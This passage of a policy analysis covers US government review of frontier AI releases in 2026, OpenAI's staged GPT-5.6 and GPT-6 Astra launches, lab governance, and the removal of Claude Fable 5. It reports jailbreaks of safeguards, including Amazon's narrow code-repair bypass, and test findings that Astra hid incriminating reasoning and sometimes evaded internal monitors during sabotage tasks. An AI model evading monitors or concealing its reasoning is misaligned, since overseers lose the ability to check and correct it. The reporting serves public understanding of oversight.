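The process applies to any "covered frontier model", a term the order defines by advanced hacking ability, not by size, cost or computing power. Agencies must develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no unusual hacking ability would fall outside the order. Because the tests are classified, a developer cannot work out alone whether its model counts, so the framework has to let developers ask the government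 while a model is still in development.

A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Press accounts, such as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), often describe this as 30 days before public release. But a lab that followed the order closely could wait up to 30 days for the government, then give the model to the partners, and only later offer it to the public. The order does not limit how long the partners-only stage may last.

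The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but the order doesn't forbid them to use other laws. A later section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not sue an agency simply for ignoring the language on licensing.

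The law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) and noted that it sets up substantial institutions.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI began discussing the GPT-5.6 release with officials before Anthropic shut off Fable 5, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, and the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that Altman told staff the same day that OpenAI would first release the model to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. He said this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

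The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and from the White House science and technology office. When the news broke on June 25, Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was treating all similarly capable models the same way.

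OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 partners on Friday, June 26, with three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, makes a weaker claim. It describes the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which means officials knew who the customers were but did not necessarily choose them. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that, by OpenAI's account, the company sent names and the government gave feedback. They also report that the government had approved the first users, which fits Altman's memo better than the announcement. The arrangement resembled the joint selection of trusted partners in the June 2 order,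 although the framework was not due for another five weeks.

Under its own safety framework, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone. It rated all three models High for cybersecurity, not Critical, and considered its safeguards sufficient. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Even so, OpenAI wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. The announcement therefore gives two reasons for the limited launch: the government's request and the company's own caution.

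OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It called the preview a short-term step and did not want government control of access to become the "long-term default", because such control kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The June 2 order partly supports the point about defenders, since it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

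The request also divided people who had supported the administration's approach to AI. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, now wrote of Trump's pro-innovation strategy that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement was very important, but that officials still had to find the right balance between safety and broad access.

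During the preview, CAISI tested the models and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch on July 9. By July 8, other outlets were also reporting that the White House had cleared the model. OpenAI released it to the public as scheduled, 13 days after the preview began.

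According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities impressive. It isn't clear what the changes were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on release day in July, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The stricter safeguards could be a result of the talks, but OpenAI had already warned in June that the preview's safeguards might block legitimate work, and the card's introduction attributes the strictness to the company's own decision to start conservatively.

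### Whether OpenAI could have refused

A White House official disputed that the administration had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official said the government's tests and meetings were voluntary and pointed to the licensing language in the June 2 order.

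This is mostly right as a statement about the law. OpenAI had received no order, and no statute required it to get permission before releasing a model to the American public. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reporting. Altman told his staff that officials were approving customers, and Axios's source said Lutnick wanted to be sure the government had approved the model. OpenAI also adopted an arrangement it openly disliked, which would be odd if the decision had been entirely its own.

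Twelve days before he spoke to Altman, Lutnick had signed the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline. He could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, whether or not it would have held up in court. OpenAI said it complied because doing so was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected a refusal to delay the wider launch. None of this shows that anyone threatened the company. OpenAI had been working with officials before the Anthropic order, and Anthropic had itself limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. OpenAI might well have staged the release of GPT-5.6 without being asked, but it seems much less likely that it would have let the government review its customer list.

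If the government never grants permission, as the official's denial implies, a lab that has been through testing has no approval to rely on later. Anthropic believed it had explicit approval for Fable 5, but it received an export control directive three days after launch. OpenAI was in the same position on July 9, because the June 2 order would not have prevented Commerce from restricting GPT-5.6 the following week.

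### How the request compares with the order

| | Request to OpenAI | Order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Discussions before launch | Immediate effect; Anthropic's side also describes a 90-minute deadline by phone that afternoon |
| Reasons | Security concerns, which an unnamed source linked to "Mythos-like" capability | A general risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Reach | Everyone except about 20 partners | All foreign nationals on paper; every customer in practice |
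| Duration | 13 days; Altman had hoped for "a couple of weeks" | More than 18 days for Fable 5; "until further notice" in the letter |
| Appeal | No formal decision to challenge | Licence application, or a lawsuit on limited grounds |

The request did much less damage, mainly because it came when hardly anyone depended on GPT-5.6 yet, whereas Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using. Some early testers had come to rely on GPT-5.6. Theo Browne, chief executive of the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he had missed the model badly when his company lost access.

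A request is harder to contest than an order. Legion LegalTech could ask a court to cancel the order against Anthropic because there was a signed letter for a judge to examine. A company that OpenAI left out of the preview had no such document, and the White House would have told it to take the matter up with OpenAI. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan worry that a government without published criteria or an appeal process could favour some companies over others.

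Defenders of the informal route can point out that it was quick and left room to negotiate. Altman got his public launch almost exactly when he had hoped. He also praised the officials involved, but this is weak evidence that the process worked well, because a company that expects to need the government's goodwill again has good reason to be polite.

### The framework the White House kept private

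A White House official said the administration had finished its framework by the August deadline but declined to reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. At a meeting in early August, officials showed them the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially working from memory, Axios reported. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

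People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the text does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

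The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a strange gap in a pre-launch review, since nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The exclusion matters less while the most capable American models are closed.

Keeping the tests secret is justified because a lab that knew the threshold could train or adjust a model to score just below it, but that reason doesn't extend to the procedure. The June 2 order classifies the tests but not the framework, and the White House could have published the timetable, the confidentiality rules and the way it chooses trusted partners without revealing any test questions. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules for protecting the public do not work if only tech companies know them. Adam Thierer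 of R Street, who usually argues for lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concerns that companies the White House did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it.

### Whether pressure makes labs share less

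Some critics fear that even briefed companies will become less open. Four days after the order against Anthropic, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quoted an anonymous specialist in cyber law who asked why any frontier developer would now want to work with the government. If Anthropic believed that officials had acted drastically on inaccurate tests, the specialist argued, other labs would see cooperation as a risk. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

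1. Labs can choose how much they show officials before a launch.
2. Officials may restrict a model because of what they see.
3. A restriction costs a lab more than it gains from government testing.
4. A lab that shows officials less is less likely to face a restriction.

If all four are true, a lab that follows its commercial interests will show officials as little as it can.

The voluntary framework lets labs choose what to tell the government, although state law requires them to report serious incidents. GPT-5.6 is a good example of officials acting on what a lab shows them, since OpenAI previewed the model's abilities and the government then asked for limits because of them. Fable 5 is a weaker example because officials acted on a finding that reached them through Amazon and that Anthropic had not volunteered.

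Labs do gain something from testing. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post, reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. An attack that combined them could bypass the agent's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Other flaws take longer to fix, but a lab that hears about one privately can at least start work before anyone demands that it withdraw the product.

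The last premise is the weakest. Once a lab releases a hosted model, customers, competitors and researchers can look for jailbreaks. Amazon took two days to find one in Fable 5 and tell the Treasury Secretary. If a lab conceals a jailbreak, officials may hear about it from someone else, and the lab will then look evasive and have little time to respond.

But outsiders cannot easily discover what happens inside a lab. An AI agent that escapes from a test, or a model that hides its abilities from its developers, may leave no trace that a customer could find. A lab can reduce its risk, at least for a while, by not disclosing such incidents. The August framework does little to counter this, because it has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. If pressure makes labs more secretive, it will probably affect reports of internal incidents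 more than tests of finished models.

One reply to the critics is that labs which share early get gentler treatment later. OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 with officials for weeks and accepted a short preview, while Anthropic had to withdraw two models in one evening. But Anthropic had also let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so the comparison is weak evidence for that reply. Officials may have trusted Anthropic less for reasons unrelated to testing, such as its lawsuit against the Pentagon and the dispute over access to Mythos. The two cases do suggest that labs and officials compromise more easily before a launch, when a delay takes nothing away from existing customers.

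Anthropic has since promised officials more information, but under threat of renewed export controls, so its promises do not show that labs share willingly.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, instead expects companies to "perform for decision makers" and spend their time competing for political favour. Labs might then meet with officials more often but be less candid. The administration's preference for nearly finished models could make this worse. Officials get a realistic version to test, but by then the lab has polished it and has the most to lose from a delay.

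### GPT-6 Astra goes through review

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after the framework was complete. It was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had rated it Critical for cybersecurity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the US government had asked for no changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, adds that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, so Europe had no equivalent check before launch.

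OpenAI again staged the release. SiliconANGLE reported that Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, and that OpenAI planned to bring it to ChatGPT, Codex and its API over the following days. Both the Daybreak version and the one for ChatGPT subscribers blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities.

So a model with a lower risk rating spent 13 days in a preview with government-approved customers, while one with a higher rating was due to reach the public within days. One explanation is that officials had finished reviewing Astra before its launch, as the June 2 order intended, whereas in June they were improvising. OpenAI had also improved its protections, and its tests found Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Either explanation supports the claim that early sharing helps a lab. But Brockman is the public's only source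 for the review's outcome, and he had an obvious interest in presenting it as a success.

The critics' argument has less support here. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A company that mainly feared restrictions would have had good reason to omit these results. The disclosure wasn't entirely voluntary, since SB 53 requires a report with each new frontier model. It also reveals little about what OpenAI tells officials privately.

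The overview does not mention the US government's review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. The institute also examined how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's published documents contain more information about these outside tests than Brockman's remark does about the American review.

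According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve the most cyber-capable versions of their models for vetted users, and all three adopted this policy independently. Independence is plausible for Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview two months before the June order. It is harder to establish for a lab that began restricting access after seeing what happened to Fable 5, because that lab may have been anticipating a government request.

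The administration kept asking for commitments in the autumn. After a meeting with Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the plan as a sign that the United States will continue to let the largest developers regulate themselves. Officials cannot enforce a "morally binding" promise in court. If a company broke it, they would have to persuade the company to comply or use a power that Congress created for another purpose, as Lutnick did in June.

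## What investors and cloud partners can do to a release

The companies that finance a lab, run its models or sell them can also influence a release, although they cannot issue orders. Amazon fills all three roles for Anthropic. It has invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan, and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. Anthropic trains and runs those models partly on Amazon's chips, as The Decoder points out. Amazon also competes with Anthropic through its Nova models. Google also owns part of Anthropic, offers Claude on Google Cloud and develops the rival Gemini models.

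No investor is known to have forced a lab to withdraw a model by voting, refusing money or cutting off computing power. Amazon did contribute to the withdrawal of Fable 5 by giving information to officials, who then decided how to respond.

| Leverage | How it could delay a release | How it could hasten one | How it could end one | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Directors demand more tests | Directors replace a cautious chief executive | Directors order a withdrawal | None known |
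| Future funding | An investor holds back money until the lab meets a condition | The lab launches early to attract money | The lab can no longer afford to run the model | A condition on OpenAI's corporate structure, but none known on a release |
| Computing power | The supplier has too little capacity for a full launch | The supplier offers extra capacity | The supplier ends the contract | A shortage slowed the launch of GPT-4.5; no deliberate cut-off known |
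| Sales channel | A cloud platform waits to offer the model | A platform presses for a launch to match a rival's | A platform stops offering the model | Platforms dropped Fable 5, but only because of the government's order |
| Information given to authorities | A warning leads officials to ask for more tests | A good test result reassures officials | Officials act on a warning | Amazon's report on Fable 5 |

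### Shares, funding and computing power

Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's management. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that both hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but carry no votes except where the law requires them. A Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share if Amazon sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can therefore sell its stake, but it cannot use that stake to elect a director who would delay or rush a model's release.

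Refusing to invest more would not stop a release quickly either. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's accounts when the company applied to list its shares. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Its cash would let Anthropic ignore any single investor for a while. But it can meet the commitments only if it keeps growing or raises more money, which gives it a reason to release models quickly even if no investor asks it to.

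Investors have used funding to influence how a lab is organised. In 2025, SoftBank led a funding round for OpenAI that would have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. The condition concerned the company's legal form, but an investor could in principle set a similar condition on a launch date.

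A shortage of computing power can delay a model without anyone objecting to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Sam Altman said the company had run out of chips, so subscribers on the most expensive plan got the model before those on the cheaper paid plan. A supplier could deliberately cause the same delay by giving the capacity to another customer, as far as its contract allowed. Using several suppliers gives a lab some protection. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, wanted Anthropic's filing to include a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029, and treated the lack of such a plan as a risk that would affect the share price.

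Losing a sales channel would not usually end a release, because Anthropic also sells directly to customers. It could still end access for a bank that has to keep its data inside AWS and so uses Claude only through Amazon Bedrock. Fable 5 returned to the cloud platforms later than to Anthropic's own products, but no public account suggests that any of the platforms chose to wait.

### Why Amazon reported the flaw

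Amazon had legitimate reasons to test Fable 5 and report what it found. It was one of the original 12 companies in Project Glasswing, and many AWS customers would suffer if attackers gained abilities like Mythos's. Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic before it told officials. Andy Jassy also told Scott Bessent that every lab's models worried him, which would be an odd thing to add if he only wanted to hurt Anthropic.

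The withdrawal also harmed Amazon. The shutdown affected its cloud business, AWS, which had been selling Fable 5 for only three days (The Next Web, 2026). The order threatened the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which had confidentially submitted its first draft application to go public less than two weeks earlier.

Critics focus on Amazon's conflict of interest. Axios wrote that the episode raised questions about why Amazon would do such harm to a company in which it was a major investor. The Next Web argued that if a cloud provider could trigger export controls against a lab by calling the Treasury Secretary, companies had a new way to hurt their competitors. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but it is unclear whether he expected export controls. One Amazon engineer told them that colleagues joked that the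 company had "snitched".

Amazon might gain from Fable 5's removal as a competitor, but it would lose as an investor and a seller of the model. The conflict of interest alone therefore doesn't establish which interest, if any, influenced Jassy.

GeekWire reported that independent experts had questioned the severity of Amazon's finding. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask. If she is right, Amazon may have overestimated the danger, but it could have done so in good faith.

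Amazon's public statement, which Nolan quotes, supports neither account. Amazon said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security ...", which is compatible with a government request but does not confirm one. Only Politico's unnamed source describes such a request.

Amazon bears less responsibility if officials asked for the tests, because it could hardly have kept the results from them. If nobody asked, Jassy chose to involve the government within two days of the model's launch, when Anthropic had barely had time to respond.

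Amazon stayed out of the later negotiations between Anthropic and the government, according to Herrera and Nolan. It did help Anthropic review the report during the suspension. The dispute evidently did not end their partnership, since the two companies are now working with Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

### How Anthropic limits its shareholders

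Investors who wanted Anthropic to launch models faster could not install a more willing board without the help of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, the trust holds a special share with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no economic rights, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

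Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This limits the public to 49.9 percent, however many shares it buys. Lichtenberg describes two ways this control could weaken. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote, their share follows the split among the public's votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide. The special share also disappears if fewer than three co-founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds it.

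The trust has only indirect power over most releases. Unless a release depends on marginal risk, the trustees do not vote on its risk report. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace directors who refused. Because that could take weeks and a lab can launch a model in a day, the trustees might act too late.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The arrangement therefore protects release decisions from Amazon and Google much better than from Anthropic's own founders.

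Mowshowitz also describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They do not need expertise in jailbreaks to resist a shareholder who wants a quick launch, but they would need expert advice to recognise that Anthropic's management had misjudged a model.

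Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The directors can therefore defend a costly delay in court more easily than an ordinary board could. But the law lets them decide how to balance these interests, and they could also decide that the benefits of an early release outweighed its risks.

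### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no vote on its board when the board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. A nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit business, which was meant to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Microsoft, the largest investor and OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, then offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reports. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and the directors who had focused on safety lost their seats.

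OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. Microsoft, which had no power to reinstate him, made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering them jobs. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell some of their shares soon at a high price.

Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's dismissal. But according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not concerns about product safety. The board was also deciding who would run the company. It would probably have met much less resistance if it had only postponed one model, because employees would have kept their chief executive and most of the value of their shares.

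### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after agreeing on terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft owned about 27 percent, but the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

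Under the terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which requires directors to balance the two. But OpenAI's directors still decide what the mission requires, and they could argue that releasing a model sooner serves it.

The terms also keep the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It therefore has much more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's trust does. Its chair must not sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings.

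When the terms took effect, however, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The terms also did not remove the pressure that had defeated the board in 2023, since employees could still resign together and a large investor could still hire them.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and reduces the value of the shares it gives its employees.

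An older dispute at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how shareholders can use this pressure. The company has an independent board that protects its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune reports that seven US states then sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, mainly in Ben & Jerry's parent company, Unilever. A year later, despite the independent board's objections, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling the ice cream. The states' sales were only one of several pressures on Unilever. Unilever could sell part of Ben & Jerry's because it owned the company, whereas nobody has that power over Anthropic.

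Shareholders could push a lab to speed up a release or to delay it. A delayed launch means less revenue, but a forced withdrawal can cost more. After the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to launch its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions. A shareholder with the same fear might prefer that a lab spend another month on tests.

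Anthropic was under commercial pressure long before it listed. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it was worth about $4 billion. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, one longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew do so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Anthropic was still private when it dropped its promise to pause. It delayed pretraining for its next model in the same month that its shares began trading, so listing did not prevent such delays, at least at first.

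Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance their duties. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion earlier in 2026, that meant about $19 billion in shares. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A shareholder could accuse the directors of neglecting profit or safety, though the law strongly protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in it.

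### What a listed lab has to disclose

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the material risks of investing in it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its likely size, so even an unlikely withdrawal can be material if it would be expensive. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 18 days of revenue came to about $3.3 billion. The June suspension would have cost only part of such a sum, because customers could still use older Claude models.

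After listing, a company must report significant changes in these risks and announce certain events within four business days. Those events do not specifically include a government order to withdraw a product. Nasdaq's broader rules require companies to publish important news promptly, except in unusual circumstances. A listed lab that received a 90-minute ultimatum might have grounds to stay silent during the talks, but it would have to tell investors soon after shutting the model down. It also could not describe such orders as purely hypothetical after receiving one, because that would mislead investors.

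In its prospectus, Anthropic recounted the June order and warned that similar actions could happen again and could seriously damage its reputation, whatever the final outcome. Reuters saw the prospectus before Anthropic made it public, and Business Standard carries the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Government agencies provide less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), so the company has much more to lose from its commercial customers' reactions. Anthropic warned in the version of its prospectus published on October 26 that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human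 extinction*, 2026). If Anthropic granted many customers this protection, a later model withdrawal could cost it more.

Anthropic also warned investors in its public filing that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab's public statements about danger could therefore make officials more likely to act against it, or at least Anthropic thinks investors should consider the possibility. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports another warning in the filing, that new orders or laws on dealings with China could limit where Anthropic deploys its models.

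These warnings are weak evidence of how likely another order is. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. A long list also helps a company defend itself if shareholders later sue. The passage on the June order is more informative than most because it describes an event that had already happened.

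Investors had no comparable document from OpenAI that summer. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had also submitted a draft filing by June 8, but confidentially, and had not decided when to list. A company must publish its filing before it can sell shares to the public, so if OpenAI goes ahead, it will have to decide how to describe the government's part in the launch of GPT-5.6.

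## What evidence should be enough to remove a deployed model

Researchers at Amazon prompted the June order by getting Claude Fable 5 to do work that its safeguards were set to block. Anthropic and the administration agreed that this had happened, but disagreed about whether it was a good enough reason to take the model away from everyone who used it. The administration seems to have intended the removal. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called Howard Lutnick back on the night of June 12 after realising that the order would force both models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

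### Two standards of evidence

Officials asked whether anyone could get past the safeguards at all. Herrera and Nolan report that officials told Anthropic the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and were not swayed by the argument that other models could do the same. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. On this view, any way around the safeguards of such a capable model is an emergency, regardless of what the first person to bypass them found.

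Anthropic asked how much harm the bypass added beyond what other tools already allowed. Its safety framework also uses this standard, called marginal risk, for some release decisions. Under this standard, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new calls only for a repair.

Both standards can fail badly. The bypass standard treats trivial and catastrophic jailbreaks alike. The added-harm standard depends on what people have demonstrated so far, which may be very little three days after a launch.

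The choice between them depends partly on how good Mythos 5 is at hacking. Anthropic writes that the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. More than 100 security specialists and executives signed an open letter against the order, calling such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work, SC Media reports. If the signatories are right, the safeguards protect little that attackers cannot get elsewhere, but if Anthropic is right, the safeguards matter a great deal and officials had more reason to worry. Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", as The Decoder recalls. Anthropic therefore could not rest its defence on the letter's main claim without contradicting its own description of the model. It had to show that Amazon's technique never reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart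 from other models.

### Whether any model resists every jailbreak

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that probably no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, that this jailbreak was narrow, and that weaker public models could do the same work. It said that if the government removed models on such grounds, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

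The general claim about jailbreaks has good support from outside the company. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps. Such failures keep happening, CNAS explains, because a safeguard learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples covers everything a user might type. In February UK AISI had also developed an automated attack that improves itself using only the model's responses, so an attacker needs no access to the model's inner workings.

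Safeguards still vary in how hard they are to bypass. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Officials could therefore have asked how much skilled work a bypass took, which is more useful than asking whether one exists. That question would also have been more awkward for Anthropic, because Amazon's researchers needed about two days and no unusual method.

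Before the launch, UK AISI had apparently got further than Amazon did. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, writes that the institute built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic counted this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, not a finished one. But if a bypass alone were enough to justify removal, officials had the evidence they needed on June 9, and Amazon's report added little.

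### How narrow the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, describes the test in more detail in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After Fable 5 agreed to repair the code it had refused to review, the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

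Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. She argues that defenders need a model to do exactly these things, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding look somewhat worse. The two descriptions may well refer to the same kind of output. To test a repair, a programmer often writes a script that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code, and an attacker could use that script as the beginning of an exploit.

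The technique was narrow in that it unlocked one type of behaviour, finding flaws in code and demonstrating them. Nobody reported that it made Fable 5 write ransomware or break into a network. But it could presumably work on any code a user pasted in, so the number of possible targets was large.

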